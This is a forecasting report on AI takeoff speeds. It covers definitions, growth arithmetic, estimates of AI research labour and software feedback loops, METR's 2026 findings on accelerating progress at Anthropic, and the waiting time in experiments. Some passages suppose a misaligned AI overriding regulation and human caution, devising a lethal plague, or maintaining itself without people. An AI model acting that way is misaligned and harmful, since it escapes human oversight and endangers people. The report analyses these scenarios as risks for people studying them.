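# How quickly advanced AI could reshape the world once it acts

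## The question, the measures of speed and the arithmetic of growth

This report asks how long it would take for the world outside the computer to look very different once a highly capable AI begins to act, whether a company puts it to work or it acts on its own. Researchers have argued for decades about when machines will match people at thinking, but they have paid less attention to this question. The AI may think far faster than any person and still have to wait for a cell culture to grow, a factory to be built or a regulator to sign a permit. Published answers range from days to many decades, partly because the people giving them use the same words for different things.

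Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. In his *Takeoff speeds report* for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines cognitive work to include everything a worker could in principle do remotely and everything the brain does on site. His example is a plumber, who takes in the sights and sounds of the problem, chooses a plan and decides what to do second by second. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Lifland and colleagues, 2025) defines it in almost the same words.

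Both terms are loosely defined. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, disputed a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition. Someone who calls a less capable system AGI will date its arrival earlier, and so report a longer wait between AGI and a transformed world, even if they expect the same events as everyone else.

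"Takeoff" usually means the rapid change around AGI, and Davidson distinguishes two kinds. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities grow around the level of AGI, and impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effects on the world outside the computer grow. He measures capability takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn from them, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority. Firms need not have adopted the AI, so this measures only its ability.

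In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson guessed about three years for that stretch. He guessed that the matching stretch of actual use, from AI doing 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, would take about ten years if the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its makers intended. New technologies typically take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms that stand to lose will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions even to AI they have good reason to trust. His formal model leaves out such delays, so the ten-year figure is his tentative judgement.

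AI's impact can also grow faster than its abilities. A laboratory might keep its best systems for its own research and release them only when they stop yielding gains there, in which case years of improvement would reach the economy at once. A misaligned AI might have little effect on the economy while regulation and human caution restrain it, then override both as soon as it can. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two and the harder to forecast.

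### Where the question came from

The founding argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The passage, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper reprint in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, includes the proviso that the machine be sufficiently docile, but gives no rate. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how sudden and how local such an explosion would be, in a series of blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its tools to itself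 and uses each generation to build the next until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build tools for building better tools and in 1968 gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky emphasized recursion, the speed at which a system's output becomes an improvement to the system itself, and thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. His own earlier model,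 however, had an economy of machine workers doubling within months.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by length: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. The research group AI Impacts pointed out that the criteria for whether a takeoff had happened remained ambiguous. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise over eight years before two. Otherwise it is fast. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that before anyone built AGI, someone would build a slightly worse version that would already transform the world.

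"Slow" in this sense describes the shape of the curve. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, which would feel fast to anyone living through it. One post is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, because a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date. By the same test, the Industrial Revolution was also slow. Using David Roodman's historical estimates, Davidson gives world output a doubling time of 223 years for the period ending in 1820, 83 years for the one ending in 1870 and 33 years for the one ending in 1913. Each doubling time is between two and three times shorter than the one before. AI Impacts could find jumps of more than fourfold only before 3000 BC, where the figures are largely guesswork.

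### Making the question answerable

"Will AI change the world quickly?" has no answer until someone fixes what counts as change and what AI is doing the changing. Denain and Ho, in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), propose a procedure with three steps:

1. Pick a specific technology and define it concretely. Their example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, a machine that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
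2. State the assumed AI. One might assume AIs that can replace any remote worker and need one high-end chip each to run, or fix how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

They complain that futurists have closely studied how good AIs might become but have hardly studied how difficult particular technologies are to build, although a nuclear weapon is plainly harder to develop than an axe. The procedure also applies to outcomes that need little invention. One could ask how long ten million AIs, each equal to a top human expert and working at human speed, would need to raise the world's stock of working general-purpose robots from 100,000 to a billion, given today's factories and laws. Someone who disagrees with an answer can point to the step they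 think is wrong.

Denain and Ho argue that a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do is informative even if nobody can model one, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion AIs at the level of top experts could build some technology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones could too. But showing that expert-level AIs would probably fail wouldn't settle whether smarter ones would succeed. At most, it would identify the ability on which the dispute depends.

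Exploratory engineering is a tradition of working out from known physics whether a future device could function. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did this for the replicating probes, and Damon Binder has done it for solar power built by abundant robot labour. Binder's is the only public case Denain and Ho know of that starts from explicit assumptions about AI. The tradition has had some notable successes, though Denain and Ho admit that they selected these examples. It is good at showing that something can be built, but the third step is to estimate how long that would take, which requires more than a design on paper. Analogies from biology help even less. Fruit fly populations can double in days, so physical things can multiply that fast, but Denain and Ho regard this as weak evidence about what an AI could build.

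### What to measure

World output, the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP), is the traditional measure. It tracks military power, technological progress and productive capacity reasonably well, and governments already collect the data. Davidson measures impact takeoff as the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent, the rate at which he expects people to struggle to keep up.

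GDP can still mislead badly, because it counts things at what people pay for them and AI may make many things nearly free. A household might spend $100 on a fixed basket of goods, half of it on things AI can make and half on things it cannot. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and if AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50. The same $100 buys 1.8 baskets in the first case and 2 in the second, although the productivity of the AI-made half differs a thousandfold. A reader commenting on Wiblin's interview with Cotra noted that the world now has vastly more AI-generated video than ten years ago, but that it adds almost nothing to GDP because it costs so little to make. Spending would meanwhile drift towards status goods, which stay scarce however much AI produces.

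Scarce physical inputs also hold output down. In Davidson's growth model, if the stock of machines and the level of technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might then raise GDP by much less than a factor of two, even though ten times as much thinking would be available for designing a weapon or a drug. Denain and Ho cite the possibility that real GDP growth could even fall during an automation that anyone would call explosive. And even if we knew that world output had risen exactly a hundredfold, we would not know whether people could upload their brains or whether an AI could build a weapon with which to take over.

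*A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in two parts, one driven by AI and one by everything else. If the AI part starts at 1 percent of total output and doubles every year while the rest stays constant, total output grows by 1 percent in the first year, about 14 percent in the fifth and 56 percent in the eighth. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but for the first few years its growth would be almost invisible in the national accounts.

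Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose critique of GDP Davidson cites, prefers to ask when the world passes a point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to change the outcome. That point need not coincide with any change in output. Speeding up the whole economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Winning a political struggle, or persuading the authorities that a flawed safety method works, might take an AI less time and fewer resources. European expansion is a loose precedent. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output had barely begun to accelerate. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay ordinary until the AI kills everyone, so that output statistics never show a boom. The point of no return is hard to use as a measure because people may not recognise it even as they pass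 it, but it is still the right endpoint for anyone concerned with whether a response will come in time.

Cotra prefers to measure speed by scientific and technological progress. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she takes as her baseline the average pace of discovery and improvement over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year would then bring.

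On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself to a level far beyond human within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then needs only months, weeks or even days to produce what would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. On the slow view, this feedback loop starts only once machines also do the physical work behind AI, including making the chips. Growth is more gradual, and people see signs of it in the physical world before AI fully automates science. Once science is automated, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. On the third view, there is no takeoff, and AI either speeds up research modestly or only keeps progress from slowing.

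Cotra set out the serious argument for this last view in the Wiblin interview. Output per person in the richest economies has grown at around 2 percent a year for a century or more. Electricity, radio, television and computers all arrived in that time, and none of them visibly raised that rate. On this account, new technology keeps growth at 2 percent. The other camp looks at a longer record, in which growth rose from perhaps 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC to 2 percent. It explains the rise by a loop in which more people had more ideas, and those ideas fed more people. If AIs and robots could do everything needed to make more AIs and robots, the loop would close again, without the wait for children to grow up. Sceptics fairly reply that output figures for antiquity are too poor to support this argument. But both camps accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth several times over,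 so growth is not fixed at 2 percent. They still disagree about whether AI closes the loop or only speeds up part of it.

The yardstick also has weaknesses. Nobody publishes an index of years of progress, batteries and spacecraft have not advanced at the same rate, and the unit assumes that the human pace would have held steady. But it helps explain why people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about the danger. Of two people who expect AGI in 2030, one may expect 2050 to differ from today about as much as today differs from 2000, while the other, like Cotra, may see a good chance that it will differ as much as today does from the age of hunter-gatherers. The first country to reach AGI can probably impose its will on the rest if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, but probably not if it becomes a lead of a year or so. An AI could do without people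 if it could quickly devise a lethal plague and machinery to keep itself running afterwards, but it would need them if it had to wait decades for robots. Slowing AI down to gain a year or two is worth a great deal if takeoff will be fast and very little if no takeoff is coming.

A count of robots is the most tangible measure. It suits Cotra's proposed milestone of self-sufficient AI, a population of AIs that controls enough machinery to maintain itself and grow if every human died. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra asked whether one should simply extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee objected that a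 robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not economically viable, however many the makers ship. The count therefore has to cover only robots at work and account for the repairs they need.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Most estimates of physical change come down to how many times something must double and how long each doubling takes. If a quantity starts at N₀ and grows continuously at rate r, then after time t it has reached

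N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt).

Setting N(t) to twice N₀ gives the doubling time, T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. A continuous rate of 0.10 a year means a doubling in about seven years. News reports usually give growth as a percentage over a year, g, which converts to a continuous rate by r = ln(1 + g). The two rates are nearly equal when small but differ more as growth gets faster. An economy that grows 100 percent in a year has g = 1, r ≈ 0.69 and a doubling time of exactly one year.

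The number of doublings needed to grow from one quantity to another is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Going from 100,000 robots to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, doublings. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the total time.

| Growth in one year | Doubling time | From 100,000 to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 465 years |
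| 5 percent | 14 years | 189 years |
| 20 percent | 3.8 years | 51 years |
| 100 percent | 1 year | 13.3 years |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 4,096-fold | 1 month | 1.1 years |

An error in the doubling time affects the estimate far more than an error in the endpoints. Raising the number of robots needed from one billion to ten billion adds 3.3 doublings, which lengthens the total time by a quarter, while a tenfold error in the doubling time makes the total wrong by a factor of ten. It is therefore rarely worth arguing over whether transformation takes a billion machines or several billion until the doubling time is settled.

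Most of the growth also comes late. With a doubling every year, the stock reaches about 100 million after ten years, a tenth of the target, and the other nine tenths arrive in the remaining three years and four months. An observer who judged progress by the share of the target reached would think the process had barely started when three quarters of the time had passed.

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but it seldom does. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, because the factories improve. The 13.3 doublings then take about seven and a half years instead of thirteen. If each takes 10 percent longer than the one before, because good sites and skilled suppliers run short, the 13.3 doublings take about twenty-five years. Any wait before the first doubling, for instance to develop a robot worth copying,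 adds to the total, and faster growth later does not shorten it.

The same arithmetic can show what a forecaster has assumed. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype with the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Starting from a single machine, that is 27 to 30 doublings, or one every four to nine months on average. The early doublings mean little because the first few thousand robots would come from a pilot line, but even counting from a thousand machines, the average is one every six to fifteen months. That is about as fast as the yearly doubling Cotra put to him. Much of the difference between her ten years and his fifty must therefore come from the wait for a prototype good enough to copy.

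## Estimating how much thinking an AI could do in a month

Any estimate of how fast an AI could change the world starts from how much thinking it supplies. A convenient unit is the researcher-year, the thinking that one competent researcher gets done in a year of ordinary employment. If N copies of an AI run at once, each at s times a person's speed, and the quality of their thought is q times the person's, then

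researcher-years per calendar month = N × s × q / 12.

A million AI copies working at human speed and human quality supply about 83,000 researcher-years a month. A thousand copies that each run a thousand times faster supply the same total, but each of them gets through 83 years of consecutive thought in a month, while each of the million gets through one month. Either group could review a million separate pieces of code in that time, but only the fast group could finish a proof that would take one mathematician decades because every step depends on the one before.

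The difference in working hours between people and AIs is easy to forget or count twice. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while an AI can work all of them, or about 4.4 times as many. Below, s is the ratio of the work an AI does in a month to the work a person does in a month, so it already includes the AI's extra hours.

Quality is the hardest of the three to put a number on. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat a better model as equivalent to having more copies of a weaker one. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer imply that one ECI point is equivalent to having 16 to 35 percent more copies. Sixteen points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which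 Anthropic released in February 2025, from its later Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, the improvement is equivalent to having between 11 and 120 times as many copies. The range is wide partly because the trade-off combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of model. The conversion also fails when a problem requires an idea that no number of weaker copies would have had. It is safer to set quality, q, at 1, the level of a top human expert, and let speed and the number of copies vary. The result is then a lower bound for any smarter AI.

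### Why clock rates do not give thinking speed

The clock speed of an AI chip isn't a measure of how fast the AI thinks, as Ege Erdil explains in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. People often estimate serial speed by comparing the chip with the brain. The chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second and synapses fire at most about 100 times a second, so they conclude that the AI must think ten million times faster.

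Nothing useful happens in one tick. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. Matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds however small the matrices are, and a multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100. A large language model might have 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and every layer has to wait for the one before it. One pass through the model therefore takes at least

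200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds.

Each pass produces one token, a word or part of a word, so the model can write about 50 tokens a second. The chip can handle many other requests during each 20-millisecond pass, so it is easier to run more copies of the model than to make each copy faster.

A reply in the discussion under Erdil's essay converts 50 tokens a second to about 20 words a second, against perhaps one for a person typing quickly. That makes the AI 20 times faster, compared with the factor of ten million suggested by clock speeds. Another commenter objected that a machine with a dedicated circuit for every connection in the model could run about a million times faster than a brain. They estimated that it would need some 2,400 times the hardware that people then thought served one instance of GPT-4. They didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower systems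 that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon. Serial speed is therefore partly an economic choice. A company can also give up some quality for speed by using a model with fewer layers.

The figure of 50 tokens a second is for A100-era hardware, so an estimate for a particular AI should start from that system's measured rate and the number of tokens it uses to reach an answer. Suppose a model uses 60,000 tokens on a problem that takes a researcher an hour. At 50 tokens a second it finishes in 20 minutes, three times as fast as the researcher. At 500 tokens a second it finishes in two minutes, 30 times as fast. If it needed twice as many tokens to get the same answer, both speedups would be halved.

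### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes a scenario in which every employee of an AI company gets 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Each employee's copies would do 900 times as much work as one person, or 75 researcher-years of work a month. A company with 1,000 researchers would get 75,000 researcher-years a month.

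Its serial speed, however, has risen only 30-fold, so in a month one line of thought advances as far as a person's would in two and a half years. A chain of reasoning that would take one person ten years would still take four months, even with a thousand more copies.

Extra copies also duplicate work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. Charles Jones's model of economic growth, which Cunningham and colleagues adapt to AI, accounts for this by raising the quantity of research labour to a power λ, with a λ below one representing these losses. If λ were 0.5, to take an illustrative value, 30 copies would be worth about five and a half researchers. Running faster causes no such loss when thought is the only input, because the whole collaboration speeds up together. The 900-fold labour would then produce about 160 times the progress.

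### Computing power for experiments

AI research depends on more than thought. In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers put their scenario to five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They asked each one how much faster a past project of at least a month would have gone in that scenario, and how long three, ten and thirty years of ordinary AI progress would take. The researchers thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. If 900 times the labour speeds up progress by only that much, each doubling of labour raises the pace by 7 to 36 percent.

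Most of them blamed the time it takes to run experiments. Testing an idea for a better training method requires training models, and one researcher said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. They disagreed about how much more the copies could learn from the same chips. One thought that good researchers already choose their experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better ones could help a lot. A third said that some experiments rest on a confused question, and that the mistake becomes obvious only after the results are in.

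Small experiments would benefit most, since writing the code usually takes longer than running it. But their results can mislead. Training a model on human ratings of its answers worked for GPT-3 but might not have helped GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested the idea only on small models could have rejected it. Some work, such as designing better prompts and the software that lets a model use tools, needs very few chips, so the supply of chips would limit the copies less there.

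The interviewers found these five people through their professional networks and considered them representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario was also generous because it gave the company extra chips to run the copies. A real company has to divide its chips between thinking and experimenting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share going to its own coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months. That suggests the company found the extra thinking worth the chips, although the share may still be small if it started out tiny. Nobody has yet measured well how far extra thinking can replace experiments. One attempt, based on changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, was inconclusive.

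### Three ways the supply could grow

The estimate so far is based on a fixed supply of thought, but that supply would grow if the AIs worked on improving AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chip factories. They measure the gains in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it.

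| Loop | Work that AI must take over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50 percent | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chipmakers and their suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65 percent | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80 percent | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

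"Accelerates" here means that each doubling of effective compute comes sooner than the last. This happens if doubling the input to a loop more than doubles its output. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the 50 percent odds of acceleration are little better than a guess. The odds for chip production are higher because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. All the percentages are rough and don't account for regulation or conflict.

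An estimate for the first few months only needs to include the software loop, because a chip that an AI designs in January won't be running in large numbers by March. Training a new model from scratch would take about three months, but some software gains would arrive sooner because companies can improve a finished model with further training in much less time.

Delays also limit how explosive the growth can be. In many economic models of self-improving AI, capability grows at a rate proportional to some power of its current level, and if that power exceeds one, capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as continuous, but each system has to exist before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback the generation time. If it never falls below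 some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each generation adds.

In an old toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, fitting infinitely many doublings into four years. This requires the time for each generation to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but that software is a tiny part of what makes an AI better at research, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out unless the model itself improved too.

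Generation time T and doubling time D are related by

D = T / log₂(gain per generation).

If each generation doubles efficiency, cutting the generation time from three months to one raises a year's growth from 16-fold to 4,096-fold. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI takes over the research and shortens each generation, then settle into a fast exponential once the generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Growth on this path would stay finite, but it could still be very large within a single year.

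### Whether the software loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three responses: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much the AI's abilities improve with better algorithms, and how much research effort grows with better abilities. If the product exceeds one, progress keeps accelerating without any more people or chips. They set the first response at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They set the second at 6.5, meaning that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points. For progress to keep accelerating, each additional ECI point must therefore increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

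They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Sixteen ECI points later, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9 percent per point because the sixteenth root of four is about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the recent value to be higher than the early one.

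A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a good deal. With 9 percent instead of 15, the product is about 0.56. A 1 percent gain in efficiency then produces, through better AI, a further gain of 0.56 percent, which produces another 0.31 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. Progress would be much faster than growth in people and chips alone would make it, but it would fade if that growth stopped.

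The loop will probably weaken as it runs. Some improvements have little room to grow. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast. Other improvements help only in large training runs. In the extreme case, AI researchers could invent a decade's worth of better algorithms in a month and then have to wait for enough chips to use them. The gains may also be concentrated in tasks where a computer can check the answer. A laboratory's AIs might then become extremely good at programming and mathematics while their judgement about messier research hardly improved.

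### What happened in 2026

The best direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. From August to October 2026, its staff had access to Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's overall judgement was that progress was about twice as fast, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

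Companies have been buying more chips, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster progress. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published case therefore relies on benchmark scores, which favour tasks with clear answers, and on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,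 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

Other measures point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding AIs must have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, though colleagues at METR disagree. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

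METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment that avoids that problem. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. By the 15 percent criterion, that speed-up would be enough for a self-sustaining loop if the two models were less than about four ECI points apart and the task represented all of AI research. The task doesn't represent all AI research, because a script's running time is unusually easy to score and research also needs chips. The experiment was also a pilot, but repeating it across many kinds of research task would do more to settle the question than another survey.

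The 2026 figures also suggest that the lowest estimates from the 2024 interviews may have been too low. The most pessimistic answer was that 900 times as much labour would double the pace of progress. If METR is right, Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace with AI that still needs people to direct it. Either computing power limits research less than the pessimists thought, or the index overstates how much has changed.

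### Values to carry forward

The table gives the supply of thought for each human researcher whose work the AI can do, assuming the AI thinks as well as a top expert. The low value for speed comes from the 50-tokens-a-second example above, and the high column starts from Forethought's scenario of 30 copies at 30 times the speed. The other starting values are round numbers chosen to span a reasonable range.

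| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies per researcher | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Serial speed | 3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| Researcher-years per month at the start | 2.5 | 25 | 75 |
| Growth of the supply in the first year | 3.3-fold | 30-fold | 3,300-fold |
| Researcher-years per month after a year | 8 | 750 | 250,000 |

In the low case, the supply grows only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate grows about 3.3-fold a year. The middle case adds software progress at twice its earlier rate, so efficiency rises ninefold in a year instead of threefold. This assumes that the compute needed to run models falls as quickly as the compute needed to train them. In the high case, the software loop accelerates and raises efficiency a thousandfold before it fades, as in one of the scenarios Forethought finds fairly plausible.

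The middle column is the best starting point, because it requires only that the pace METR measured at Anthropic continue and spread. The high column requires the loop to cross a threshold that it had probably not crossed by September 2026. The low column becomes more likely if chips for experiments turn out to be the main limit on progress, or if companies use the efficiency gains to run smarter models rather than more copies.

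The total needs to be read together with the serial speed, or how fast a single copy thinks, because more chips and cheaper models mostly increase the number of copies. Even in the high case, where the supply of thinking grows 3,300-fold, a line of thought that would take one person ten years may still take four months at the end of the year.

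## Estimating how much of research and engineering is waiting

Cells don't grow faster when the scientist studying them thinks faster. So an estimate of how quickly an AI could finish a research project has to separate time spent thinking from time spent waiting for a culture to grow, a part to arrive or a patient to finish a year on a drug.

Suppose people would spend a fraction p of a project's total time thinking and the remaining 1 − p waiting. An AI that thinks s times as fast does the thinking in p/s of the original total, but the waiting still takes 1 − p. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

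S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to computers with many processors. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If a tenth of the time is waiting, p is 0.9, and the project can't go more than ten times faster, however fast the thinking becomes.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an everyday example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence. A shopping trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster. The table applies the formula to the low, middle and high serial speeds estimated above for AI.

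| Share of time spent waiting | Gain at 3 times human speed | At 10 times | At 30 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10 percent | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 2.9 | 9.2 | 23 | 100 |
| 0.1 percent | 3.0 | 9.9 | 29 | 1,000 |

The formula can also be used to estimate the share of time spent waiting from an expected speedup. The AI researchers Forethought interviewed thought that copies running at 30 times human speed would make their projects 2 to 20 times faster. If waiting were the only reason the speedup fell short of 30 times, it would make up between 2 and 48 percent of a project's time.

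Timesheets understate the waiting, because people fill it with other work. If a culture takes two weeks to grow and the team has two weeks of analysis to do in the meantime, nobody is idle and the timesheets show no waiting. An AI ten times as fast would finish the analysis in a day and a half, but the culture would still take two weeks. So 1 − p should be the time the project would take if all thinking were instantaneous, divided by the time it takes now.

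### Kelly's objection and Amodei's estimate

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against a sudden transformation mainly on the grounds that research involves waiting. In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he quoted a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out how to design proteins in a few hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories and two days later receives the parts of a nanomachine by courier. He called the scenario's assumption that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argued that no amount of reading would reveal how cells age, because people have not yet collected the necessary data, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulated cells can run fast, he acknowledged, but someone has to test the simulation against real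 cells, which are slower.

Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly. He never estimated how long the necessary experiments would take, so his argument counts against a transformation within days but does little to rule out one within five years. He still concluded that his readers need not worry about such a transformation in their lifetimes.

In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, tried to put numbers on the problem. He proposed asking how much additional intelligence helps with a given task and what holds the task back once intelligence is plentiful. His list has five entries:

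- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the conduct of governments.
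- Physical laws set absolute bounds, for example on how densely anyone can pack computation.

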